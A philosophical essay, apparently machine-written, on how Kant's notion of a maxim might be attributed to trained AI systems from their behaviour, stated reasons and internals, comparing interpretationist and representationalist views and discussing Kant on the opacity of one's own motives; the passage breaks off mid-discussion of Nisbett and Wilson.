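# Attributing Maxims to Trained AI Systems from Behavior, Stated Reasons and Internals

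## What a maxim is and why a trained system does not come with one

In Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, a maxim is the principle on which a person acts. It specifies an act, the circumstances in which to do it, and the end it serves. Kant held that the moral worth of an action lies in its maxim. His best-known test of right and wrong, the universal law test, also starts from a maxim, so anyone who wants to apply it to an AI system needs to know the system's maxim. Most current AI systems are neural networks that developers produce by training, and nobody writes down the principle on which such a network acts, if there is one. An observer has to attribute a maxim to it from what it does, the reasons it gives, and what happens inside it when it runs.

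### The parts of a maxim

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant calls a maxim the subjective principle of willing, the principle on which an agent actually acts. It is subjective because it belongs to that agent and reflects her condition, often including her ignorance and inclinations, not because it is a matter of taste. Kant contrasts it with the practical law, the principle on which she ought to act, which is objective because it holds for every rational being.

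Kant gives maxims no fixed form, and interpreters have supplied several. According to Kahn (2024), in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, John Rawls required a maxim to take roughly this form: do X in circumstances C to bring about Y, unless Z. This gives the circumstances, the act and the end. Mandle (2023) argues in *Maxims* that a maxim must also include the incentive (Kant's *Triebfeder*), which is what the agent takes to be good about the act or its end, such as profit or fairness. Velleman, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, instead uses "incentive" for the thing wanted. Mandle's sense is more useful for attribution because it separates two people who do the same thing with the same end but see different merits in it.

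Kant's example of a false promise has all four parts. A man believes he is short of money (circumstances). He borrows and promises to repay, though he knows he never will (act). He does it to get the money (end), and it appeals to him because it is to his own advantage, which Kant calls self-love (incentive).

The universal law test is Kant's requirement that people act only on maxims which they can at the same time will as universal laws. To apply it, the borrower imagines a world in which everyone in distress makes false promises to repay, as if by a law of nature, and checks whether he could still act on his maxim there. He could not, because nobody in that world would believe his promise and lend him the money. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, the contradiction is that he has to conceive of a world that both has and lacks a practice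 of taking people at their word. His maxim needs that practice, and the universal version of the maxim rules it out. Other maxims fail for a different reason. Kant thinks a prosperous man who resolves never to help anyone can conceive of a world of such people but cannot will it, since he may one day need help himself.

The result of the test depends on which maxim is tested, and an agent can describe one act under many maxims. Velleman imagines wanting credit for a textbook that he did not write. His maxim would be to tell people that he wrote it in order to get them to believe it. This fails the test because if everyone knew that wanting to be believed was reason enough to make a claim, nobody would believe the claim. He then tries saying that he doesn't care whether anyone believes him and just likes the sound of the words. That maxim passes, but he knows it was never his, so the result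 has no bearing on whether the lie is permissible. The result is just as irrelevant when an outside judge tests the wrong maxim by mistake.

### The shopkeeper

Kant's best-known illustration of the difference between an act and its maxim is a shopkeeper. Where there is much trade, a prudent merchant does not overcharge inexperienced customers but keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that a child pays the same as anybody else. His customers are served honestly, but Kant considers three reasons he could have for doing this. He could be acting from a principle of honesty, from a fondness for his customers that keeps him from favoring one over another, or from concern for his business, which would suffer if people learned that he cheated. Kant dismisses the fondness as implausible in a merchant and concludes that this one acts for his own advantage.

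| Why he charges the fair price | End | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The fair price itself | Fair dealing is a duty |
| Liking for the customers | The fair price itself | He is fond of them |
| Care for reputation | Long-run success of the business | Profit |

The act is the same in every row. The merchant who cares for his reputation has a different end from the other two, but the honest merchant and the fond one share an end, because both charge the fair price for its own sake. Mandle bases the need for an incentive on Kant's next example. Most people preserve their lives because they want to live, but a person who has lost that wish through grief may still do so from duty. Neither acts for a further end, yet ordinary moral judgment treats them differently, so the maxim must contain something besides the act and the end.

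Kant says at the outset that the merchant is prudent, so it follows that the merchant acts for advantage. As Mandle notes, Kant stipulates the maxims in his examples, although he holds that nobody observes a maxim directly, even her own. Stipulating them is harmless when the purpose is to explain what a good will is, but it does not help a customer find out which kind of merchant she is dealing with.

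### Maxims as causal laws

Mandle uses Kant's theory of causation to explain what the customer would have to establish. An observer who says that the current carried a ship downstream is claiming more than that the ship was in the positions he saw. He implies that it would have drifted the same way with one more sailor aboard or a coat of red paint, but not that it would have drifted with the anchor down or against a strong enough wind. His claim relies on the common-sense law that floating things go where the current goes. That law supports counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had been otherwise), but only within limits.

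A maxim, for Mandle, is a causal law whose scope is a single agent. To attribute the fair price to the merchant is to say that it was no accident, and that he would still have charged it if the child had been taller, come five minutes later or bought something else. More remote counterfactuals reveal more about which maxim he acts on. Suppose he could overcharge and be confident that neither his name nor his business would suffer, as if he had the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story. If he would then overcharge, that is evidence that he acts for reputation, and if he would not, the reputation maxim looks doubtful. Fondness is harder to tell from honesty, and to separate them one would presumably want to see him with a customer he dislikes. Two maxims can therefore imply the same conduct in every sale the merchant ever made but different conduct in sales that never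 took place, and on Mandle's account these differences distinguish one maxim from another.

None of this requires the merchant to have had the maxim in mind. Mandle is explicit that to attribute a maxim is to claim nothing about the agent's consciousness or about how she deliberated, if she deliberated at all. This makes his account attractive to anyone studying machines, since it does not turn on an inner monologue. But he does require a capacity. The agent must be able to reflect on her actions, to exercise practical reason and to determine the maxims on which she acts, because this is what makes her responsible for them. (Whether she must also have adopted the principle as her own reason is a further dispute.)

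Another part of the account is hard to apply to a network. Mandle follows Kant in holding that a free agent gives maxims to herself, independently of outside causes, and that they are not laws of nature. A network's outputs follow from its inputs, its weights and, where the system samples at random, a random number. A physiologist could describe the merchant in similar terms, and Kant's reply was that theory can neither prove nor rule out freedom, while people who act cannot help presupposing it. With a network, it is not at all clear who would presuppose it. The demand for a principle that supports counterfactuals still applies, and an observer can investigate this without settling anything about freedom.

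People act on many maxims at once, some as general as helping others and some as specific as helping this neighbor today. An honest merchant has a general maxim of justice and another of pursuing his own happiness, and on an ordinary day charging the fair price serves both. When they conflict, he has to rank them, and Mandle treats this ranking as a higher-order maxim. There may therefore be several true answers to the question of what the merchant's maxim is. Kahn lists as an open dispute how general a principle must be to count as a maxim.

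Scholars also disagree about whether every action has a maxim. According to *Maxims and virtues* (2002), perhaps the most basic idea of Kantian moral psychology is that behavior counts as action only if the agent performs it on a maxim. Mandle agrees that every action has one. He relies on Kant's remark that an incentive can move a free agent only if she has taken it up into her maxim, and on lecture notes from 1792–93 in which Kant says outright that a human being always acts according to maxims. He admits that the remark about incentives may concern only a person's most basic maxim, and that lecture notes are imperfect evidence. But Kant also calls it rare and admirable to act on firm principles instead of flying about "like a swarm of gnats". Some readers conclude that acting on maxims is an ideal, something people would do if reason fully governed them. Mandle replies that the rare thing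 is to hold to a general maxim over a long time. If those readers are right, even a competent adult sometimes acts on no maxim, and "none" must be a possible answer for a machine too.

### What training produces

A policy is the function from what a system has observed to the probabilities of its possible actions. For example, a program that sets prices in an online shop observes the item, the stock and whatever the shop knows about the customer, and its actions are prices. If *h* stands for everything observed so far and *a* for an action, the policy gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) that the system does *a* after *h*. A programmer can write a policy by hand, such as "charge everyone the same". Anybody can read that rule, but it contains only an act and its circumstances, not an end. Earlier work in machine ethics used whole maxims written by hand, including their ends, so the question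 of attribution never came up.

To make a trained policy, the developer instead starts with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random, so the prices are roughly random too. Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the weights. If the developer has records of past sales, the training procedure computes the probability that the network gives to the price the shop charged, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises this probability. If the developer uses reward, the network produces prices, the prices receive a score such as profit, and the procedure makes high-scoring prices more probable. If θ stands for the weights and *a*\* for the recorded action, training on records raises log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*\* | *h*), and training on reward raises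 the average reward of actions drawn from π<sub>θ</sub>.

Neither quantity is defined in terms of a maxim. If the records come from Kant's shop, where children and adults paid the same, a network that reproduces those prices gets the best possible score, whether the merchant was honest, fond of his customers or protecting his reputation. The records don't determine what the system will charge a customer who could never complain. Rewarding a system for profit doesn't establish that it pursues profit, either. The training procedure uses reward to adjust the weights, and nothing guarantees that the finished network represents profit or is guided by it. A network that learned to charge everyone the same because this was profitable during training may keep doing so where it is no longer profitable.

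A language model is a trained policy whose observations are the text so far and whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces a token, the program adds the token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, and then train it further on examples of good answers and on reward. Other software may carry out some of its tokens as commands, such as searching a database or sending an e-mail. Many models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer, which the policy produces token by token like the rest of its output. The chain of thought can influence the answer because the model continues from it, but it is not a record of the model's calculations, and an observer has to find out whether it identifies what actually produced the answer.

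People call that arithmetic the model's internals. They consist of the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input. A researcher with access can read all of them, but none is labeled "honesty" or "reputation".

Trained systems often come with written principles. Developers write instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text, and some train a model on a document describing how it should behave. An instruction is part of *h*, and a document used in training is one more influence on θ. Either may or may not lead to a policy that fits the written principle. Similarly, a sign reading "Honest prices" over the merchant's door would not have answered the customer's question.

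### Which maxim, and whether there is one

The customer in Kant's example can judge the merchant by his behavior and his stated reasons. Mandle thinks she may grow more confident, though never certain, that he acts from honesty if she sees him charge the fair price in varied circumstances, especially when he believes his reputation is safe, and if she also believes his sincere account of his reasons. Researchers can use both kinds of evidence for a language model too. They can also study its internals, which the customer cannot do with the merchant, by recording the network's activations, altering some of them and running the same case again.

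All this evidence bears on whether the system acts on a maxim at all and, if so, which one. These questions are easy to confuse, but an observer can make good progress on the second while making none on the first. If the pricing system charges the fair price even to customers who could never complain, that is strong evidence that it does not act on the reputation maxim. It does not show that the system acts on honesty, because a regularity can survive changes of circumstance without being a maxim, as the drifting ship's does. On Mandle's account, the merchant differs from the ship because he can reflect on what he does and answer for it, and no number of fair prices establishes that a network can do the same.

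The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Kant as holding that a competent moral person must regard herself as free and as bound by standards that her own reason imposes. It says that present AI systems are nowhere near this, and that calling them good or evil is a mistake, as it would be with a hurricane or a calculator. If only such persons have maxims, then present AI systems have none, and no experiment is needed to settle the question. But the entry's claim is about moral agency, and one can deny that a pricing system is a moral agent while still holding that it charges a fair price for the sake of some end. Whether that weaker claim could be true depends on what it takes for a system to have an end.

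## Choosing what would make an attribution true: best explanation or internal representation

If a pricing system charges a fair price for the sake of some end, it has at least one propositional attitude, a state such as a belief, desire or intention. Philosophers of mind disagree about what having one requires. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behavior. Representational realists hold that a system has an attitude only if one of its internal states has that attitude's content and plays the right part in causing the system's behavior. An evaluator has to choose between these views early, because the same results can be enough to identify a network's maxim under one view but not under the other.

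### Interpretationism

Interpretationism grew partly out of a puzzle about language. Suppose a visitor who doesn't know the local language hears a merchant describe a price with a word she doesn't recognize. She thinks the price is too high. If the word means "fair", the merchant has an odd belief about the price, but if it means "high", his belief is ordinary. Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of what a speaker means or believes must work out both together. Philosophers call this task radical interpretation.

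David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks a broader question. Suppose someone knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what all his parts are doing, his history, and how these facts depend on one another. Lewis asks what would make one account of Karl's beliefs, desires and the meanings of his words correct, not how a real investigator would find it. He proposes that the correct attitudes are those that fit the physical facts while conforming, more or less, to the common-sense principles by which people already understand each other.

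He lists six of these principles, four of which concern Karl's language. The other two matter more for maxims. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, so that his behavior has the highest expected utility of the alternatives open to him. The Principle of Charity requires that he believe and want roughly what he ought to, allowing for errors that his evidence and training would explain.

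Kant's shopkeeper shows why an interpreter has to consider beliefs and motives together. Suppose overcharging a customer earns him 2 coins but loses him 100 coins of future business if people hear of it. If he cares only about profit and puts the probability of discovery at *p*, overcharging has an expected value of 2 − 100*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 2 percent. Now he charges the fair price to a traveler who will never return. He may be honest, or he may care only about profit and think the chance of discovery is 5 percent. An observer can attribute almost any fair sale to concern for reputation by assuming that he thinks discovery is more likely. The principle of charity limits this by requiring the observer to attribute beliefs that his evidence would support. If he has watched hundreds of travelers leave without complaint, his evidence would not support an estimate of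 5 percent, and honesty becomes the better explanation.

It is less clear what charity requires when interpreting a network. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as would be right only if Karl, the person being interpreted, were a unique being. Karl's kind is human, but a network's kind might be its exact copies, other models with the same training, or the people whose writing it learned from. It isn't obvious which of these should set the standard for what the network ought to believe.

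Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism relies more on prediction than on what an agent ought to believe. Taking the intentional stance toward something means predicting what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that such predictions can succeed only if there is some order in the behavior, and he asks when that order is real. His example is a set of printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, producing five black bars, but random noise changed some of the dots. Listing all 900 dots in a frame takes 900 bits. Dennett's criterion is that a frame contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than this list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

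If a fraction *e* of the 900 dots break the pattern at random, specifying the exceptions takes about 900 × *H*(*e*) bits, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). This is about 73 bits at 1 percent noise and about 730 at 25 percent. At 50 percent it is 900, as many as listing every dot individually, so describing the bars saves nothing and there is no pattern. The same calculation applies if the dots represent 900 sales, black for a fair price and white for an inflated one. A maxim that predicts most of the sales can therefore be real in Dennett's sense even if the system sometimes departs from it, though the case for the maxim weakens as the exceptions increase.

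For an interpretationist, "this network acts on maxim M" is true if M belongs to the best overall explanation of what the network does and would do. Her main evidence is how the network behaves across varied circumstances. She can also use its internals, since Lewis counts facts about Karl's parts among the data, and internals may indicate how the network would behave in untested cases.

If two maxims explain the network equally well across all the facts, including every sale that might have taken place, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong. Lewis presupposes that no two Karls could be physically alike and differ in their attitudes, and says that where the physical facts no longer settle those attitudes, "there indeterminacy begins". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a stronger doctrine, on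 which there is never one uniquely correct account of what a speaker means and believes. Evaluators mostly meet a much weaker kind of tie, in which two maxims agree on the 500 cases in a test suite but may differ on the next one. If an interpretationist stops at 500, the tie shows that her evidence is incomplete, not that the network's maxim is indeterminate.

### Representational realism

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are the best-known defenders of the rival view. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) call it representationalism in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and describe it as the view that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and has the right causal role in the system as a whole. Fodor located these states in the brain, as formulas in a "language of thought". Dretske gave an account of how a physical state could be about anything. On his account, a state carries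 the information that something is so if, given suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1 when the state occurs. Smoke carries information about fire in roughly this way.

A system may contain information that it never uses, so carrying information is not enough for a belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, therefore pair an information condition with a use condition. In their example, a language model has to track whether the subject is singular or plural to predict the verb after "the keys to the cabinet". A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to recover this information. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. The researcher can then erase it and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong, which would indicate that the model was using it.

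A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too, a purely causal account implies that the state means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Realists usually answer that the state's content depends on what evolution or learning gave it the function of detecting. On this view, a trained network's states get their functions from training.

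On this view, "the pricing network acts to protect the shop's reputation" is true only if something inside the network represents the shop's reputation, or what threatens it, and this representation guides the price as an end would. (What an internal end or intention would have to look like is a large, separate question.) Behavior is still evidence, but only because it indicates what is inside. More direct evidence comes from finding a state that tracks the risk of exposure, changing it and seeing how the price responds.

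A tie in behavior therefore leaves the realist with several possibilities. The network may contain only the state that the reputation maxim requires, or only the one that the honesty maxim requires. It may also contain neither, for instance because it memorized a price for each item and represents nothing about fairness or reputation. Two networks could even charge the same price in every possible sale and still act on different maxims.

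### Thermostats and look-up tables

Critics of interpretationism complain that it makes attitudes too easy to have. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, and we can predict this by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to talk this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, report his view that ascribing attitudes is straightforward for transparent machines like thermostats but more useful for opaque ones. If usefulness is all that separates the thermostat from the merchant, the thermostat seems to have a maxim too: when the room is cold, turn on the heating in order to warm it.

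Dennett's account of patterns supplies a reply, if his criterion is tightened. Taken literally, it requires only that a description be more compact than the full list of data, and a description of what the thermostat wants is more compact than a list of every time it switched on. But "it switches on below 20 degrees" is at least as short and predicts everything the desire predicts, so attributing the desire gains nothing over this description. In the merchant's case, no comparably short rule about his muscles can replace "he wants to protect his business". Since such gains come in degrees, an interpretationist can also place the thermostat at the bottom of a scale instead of drawing a sharp line above it. Evaluators can apply the same comparison to a pricing program. If "charge everyone the list price" predicts the program's behavior perfectly, adding "out of honesty" predicts nothing more,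 and the evaluator has no ground for attributing that end.

Ned Block's objection is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that carries on an intelligent conversation by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the stored reply. By the interpretationist's standard, it seems to have the beliefs and desires of an intelligent speaker, but all it does is look things up. The objection concerns what attitudes are, so showing that such a machine could not exist would not answer it. There is good reason to think it could not exist, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

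Dennett's criterion seems to support attributing beliefs and desires to the machine. The database corresponds to the dot-by-dot list, and a description of the conversation in terms of beliefs and desires would be far shorter, so the pattern is as real as any other. An interpretationist can accept this and add that the order in the replies came from whoever filled in the table. That may well be true, but it appeals to how the behavior came about, and someone who thinks this matters has already moved some way toward realism. The realist can answer more simply that the machine has no beliefs about the subject of the conversation because nothing in it represents that subject.

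Language models are not look-up tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner point out that these models memorize some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in it. A milder version of Block's worry still applies, because a model may have memorized the well-known dilemmas in a test and have nothing comparable to guide it in other cases. An evaluator who holds either view therefore needs cases that the model is unlikely to have seen.

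### Judging people without looking inside

The corresponding complaint against realism is that it requires evidence nobody needs. People called each other honest or greedy long before anyone knew about neurons, and they were often right. If a customer can know her grocer's maxim without examining his brain, it is unclear why his brain should have anything to do with what makes her judgment true.

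The realist can reply that the objection confuses the evidence for a claim with what makes it true. Doctors diagnosed infections from fevers for centuries before anybody saw a bacterium, and their diagnoses were still about what was happening inside the patient. The customer's inference is good because the grocer is built much as she is, and a lifetime of experience with people, herself included, helps her judge what probably leads a person to charge a stranger fairly at some cost to himself. She has no such experience with networks, which may arrive at humanlike conduct by a different route. The realist can also accept a state made of activations rather than neurons, or of whatever an alien has in its head, if it has the right content and role.

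I find this reply largely successful, but it has a price.

If neuroscience found no brain states with the contents that people ascribe to one another, a realist would have to conclude that nobody had ever acted on a maxim. Paul Churchland accepts the corresponding conclusion about beliefs, denying that there are any. An interpretationist would still say that the grocer was honest.

### What the two views imply for language models

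Lederman and Mahowald start from the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, whose words have meaning only because the human writing it learned from does. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it presumably never referred to him in the training text, so it cannot have inherited its reference from there.

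Something else has to connect the name to the man. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of the people who trained the model, built it, prompted it or read its output, and find difficulties with each. For example, a randomly assembled prompt could have produced the same text without any user intending anything. The difficulty disappears if the model itself intended the name to stand for Robespierre. On an interpretationist view, the model has that intention if attributing it best explains what the model writes. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

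The argument gives only limited support for attributing maxims. It is most persuasive to readers who already give interpretationism some credence, and one can resist it by denying that the invented name refers to anyone. Even if it succeeds, it supports only an intention about how to use one name in one conversation, which is much narrower than a principle that governs conduct.

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both views and reach a divided verdict. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for internal representation. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the internal record of a square, the model's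 next move changed to fit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules of thumb rather than one consistent procedure, but the representations do guide what it does.

The evidence for stable dispositions to act is weaker. In support, Goldstein and Levinstein cite bargaining experiments in which GPT-3 offered its partner more after first playing the partner's role. They give more weight to coding agents, which are language models that break a task into steps, write and test programs, and change course when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as wanting the program to work. But slightly rewording a request can greatly change a model's behavior, and they consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

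They sketch two ways to answer it. The first treats each conversation as a separate agent, so a model that plays chess in one conversation and writes verse in another is two agents with different goals. This may let us still attribute desires, but no maxim would outlast the conversation, and an evaluator who tested one conversation would learn little about the next. The second looks for a stable goal beneath the variation, such as pleasing the user. That goal is the end of a candidate maxim, and an evaluator can test it by varying what the user would like to hear while keeping the rest of the case fixed.

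Goldstein and Levinstein think that realists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited behavioral evidence. But those internals are numbers, and it is difficult to find out what they represent. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested popular probing methods for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on. They had apparently learned to detect something that only tends to accompany truth. A probe for honesty could fail in the same way.

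### Why a maxim asks for more than a belief and a desire

Most of this debate concerns beliefs, desires and intentions. Lewis restricted his account to beliefs and desires, hoping that all other attitudes would turn out to be patterns of these. If a maxim is such a pattern, the conditions for having one are demanding.

Kant's borrower makes a false promise because he wants money and believes the promise will get it. Another man with the same desire and belief could make the same promise in a panic, but would not do it the next time he was short of money. The borrower acts on a general principle, which is to make false promises whenever he is in need. The universal law test requires this generality, because a desire for one particular loan doesn't specify what we should imagine everyone else doing.

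The principle must also be the one the agent acts on, not merely one that his act happens to fit. An honest merchant's fair price also fits the principle of charging what his neighbor charges, if the neighbor is honest too. A belief and a desire also don't determine the incentive, which is the only difference between the honest merchant and one who charges fairly because he is fond of his customers.

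An interpretationist can account for a maxim's generality by requiring that it explain conduct across a wide range of circumstances, including some where rival principles would lead to different conduct. She still has to decide how wide the range must be and how many exceptions to tolerate. The realist's difficulty is that a network might estimate the risk of exposure afresh for each customer and set the price accordingly, although no single state in it represents the rule "keep prices fair to protect the business". A strict realist would say that the network has an end on each occasion but no maxim, while a more lenient one would say that a single mechanism serving the same end in every case is enough for a maxim. The evidence that networks represent game boards or grammatical number does not settle which of them is right.

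### Which standard to use

The choice depends largely on what the attribution is for. A shop owner who wants to know what the system will charge next month's customers has good reason to be an interpretationist. She cares about conduct, so if two maxims predict the same conduct in every case that could arise, it makes no difference to her which one she names. Interpretationism is also practical for an outside evaluator who has no access to the weights and would otherwise have to attribute internal states from behavior alone.

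Realism is the better choice when the end matters in its own right, as it does for someone who wants to know whether the system is fair or only careful about its reputation. It also suits an evaluator who has the weights and expects the system to meet conditions that no test can reproduce, because by finding and altering a representation she can learn something about why the tested cases came out as they did. She must accept that the answer may be "neither maxim", or that present methods may not give her one. She should also settle on a standard before she sees the results, because otherwise it is too easy to rely on whichever looks better, the prices or the internals.

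## How certain an attribution can be: Kant on knowing one's own maxim

An evaluator who has settled what would make an attribution true must still decide how certain to be before making it. Kant's ethics seems to call for certainty, since the moral worth of an action depends on its maxim. Yet Kant denied that anyone can be certain of a maxim, even her own. Commentators call this denial the opacity thesis and disagree about what it covers and whether Kant held a strong form of it.

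### What Kant says is hidden

The main passages come from three books Kant published between 1785 and 1797: the *Groundwork*, *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* and the *Metaphysics of Morals*. The numbers below refer to volume and page in the Academy edition, the standard German edition of his works.

| Passage | Kant's claim | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *Groundwork* 4:407 | Experience cannot establish with complete certainty a single case in which the maxim of a dutiful action rested only on moral grounds | The ultimate incentive, which may be a covert impulse of self-love |
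| *Religion* 6:20 | We cannot observe other people's maxims, or always our own | The maxim itself |
| *Religion* 6:63 | Self-observation gives no certain knowledge of the basis, purity or stability of the maxims a person professes | What the maxim rests on, whether other motives are mixed in, and whether it will last |
| *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:392 | Nobody can be quite certain, in even one action, that her moral intention is pure | The purity of the motive |
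| *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:447 | Nobody knows herself well enough to say whether her incentive to do her duty comes entirely from the law | The purity of the motive, since impulses that serve her advantage may contribute |

The passage at 6:20 is the only one in which Kant says that people cannot always observe their own maxims. In the other passages, the agent knows which principle she professes but cannot be sure what moved her to act on it. The person in the *Groundwork* passage has examined himself and found nothing except duty that could have been strong enough to produce so great a sacrifice. Kant replies that self-love may still have produced it. If the incentive is part of the maxim, as Mandle holds, this person may know the act and the circumstances and still not know his maxim.

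Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes two reasons for people's ignorance of their own maxims. The ground of a person's maxims lies beyond introspection, which on Kant's theory of knowledge reveals only how people appear to themselves. People also flatter themselves, so they can mistake a selfish motive for a nobler one. Ware thinks self-deception is the greater threat because it can corrupt a person's judgment of her own conduct as well as her introspection.

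Renz (2021), in *Der Schatten der Tugend*, thinks self-deception is a symptom of a more basic limit on self-knowledge. In her reading, Kant holds that we can know our moral maxims but not whether they moved us on a given occasion. Human beings can know only what could appear in experience, and a free will causing an action could not appear there. Even a perfectly honest person would therefore face the same limit.

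Kant also mentions a more ordinary kind of ignorance. Renz notes Kant's remark at 6:393 that many people who have led long and blameless lives may simply have been lucky enough to escape temptation. The point does not depend on a theory of free will, and it applies to a pricing system that has never had a chance to cheat anybody safely.

### Whether people can know the grounds of their actions

On the common reading, Kant holds that we cannot know the ultimate grounds of what we do. Anastasia Berg argues in *Kant on moral self-opacity* (2020) that this would make acting from duty unintelligible, because for Kant a person who acts from duty is conscious that the moral law determines her will. This consciousness is part of the action itself, not something she discovers about it later.

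Berg concludes that we need not attribute to Kant the strong thesis that knowing one's own grounds is impossible, even though he thought self-opacity was everywhere. She traces this opacity to bad action. Someone who puts her own happiness first has an end with no determinate content, so she cannot clearly represent to herself what she is doing.

Halper, in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, replies that Kant's text contradicts her. At 6:393 Kant says that "in the case of any deed" the agent himself cannot tell how much pure moral content his disposition had. Halper also denies that being conscious of the moral law while acting amounts to knowing that one acts from it. A merchant may think about his duty and feel respect for it, but charge the fair price because he fears gossip. His thought of duty and his action would then be causally independent.

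This second objection seems right, and Kant himself appears to need the distinction. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, a translation of part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that the chief point in ethics is that the consciousness of duty should also be the spring of action. He would have no reason to add this if being conscious of duty guaranteed acting from duty. Berg can answer that the two are the same in the good case, and that cases which only resemble it don't show what it is like. But that answer helps only someone who already knows she is in the good case. The merchant who is afraid of gossip would sincerely describe himself in the same words as the honest one, and an observer has to tell them apart.

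Halper's own view is nearly the reverse of Berg's. He argues that opacity covers only genuinely moral action, so people can know their moral failures, though self-deception may still get in the way. A genuinely moral action, he reasons, would need a cause outside the world of the senses, which nobody can trace, whereas a selfish one would not. *Religion* 6:20 is a problem for this view. Kant says there that experience cannot show with certainty that someone is evil either, because we would have to infer an evil maxim from the evil acts. The asymmetry still has some merit. A merchant who overcharges every stranger who cannot complain is not acting on a firm maxim of honesty, whereas a merchant who charges fair prices may have another motive, however often he does so. A single overcharge proves much less, since Kant allows that people adopt good maxims and are too weak to keep them.

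### The duty to know oneself

Kant also makes "know your heart" the first of all duties to oneself (*Metaphysics of Morals* 6:441), and he holds that nobody can have a duty to do what she cannot do. Attempts to reconcile this duty with the opacity of our own maxims are useful to an evaluator because each describes an inquiry worth carrying out even though it cannot end in certainty.

One proposal is to weaken the duty of self-knowledge. Jeanine Grenberg, as Halper reports, takes it to require constant striving, not success. Halper finds it hard to see what partial success would be, since a person either acted from duty or did not. But a person can become more confident about a fact that doesn't come in degrees, so this difficulty is smaller than he suggests.

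In the second part of the *Religion*, *Concerning the Conflict of the Good with the Evil Principle*, Kant advises a person who has resolved to be better to compare her conduct since then with the resolution. If her conduct has steadily improved over a long enough time, she may conjecture that her disposition has improved too. She cannot be certain, but she has reasonable grounds for hope.

Ware raises several problems for this method. Nobody can say how long a good record must be. A good record also doesn't establish that the person would hold out under a harder test, and the person judging the record has an interest in a favorable verdict. Comparing her conduct before and after the resolution helps with the first two problems, because a large difference is informative even over a short time. For the third, Ware turns to Kant's account of conscience. Kant thinks that a person can be wrong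 about what her duty is and about what moved her, but not about whether she believes she has examined the matter carefully. This gives her conviction about her own sincerity, but not knowledge of her motive. A later article, *An erring conscience is an absurdity* (2019), supports part of this by arguing that from about 1790 Kant treated conscience as an exclusively second-order capacity.

Halper objects that careful self-examination is itself a sign of a good disposition, so if I can be sure that I examined myself carefully, I already have evidence about my disposition. That is true, but the evidence is weak, because a vain person may also examine himself thoroughly. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Self-Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2025) finds a different value in self-examination, arguing that even a failed search for one's particular motives can make a person realize that she has moral worth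 and is also flawed. That may be a good reason for people to examine themselves, but it doesn't apply to examining a pricing system.

### What people report about their own reasons

Kant based his claims about self-flattery on everyday observation. Psychologists have since tested how well people can report the causes of their behavior, and some of the errors they found involve no self-flattery.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, students memorized word pairs, some chosen to prompt a particular answer later. For example,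 students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Students who named Tide said that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

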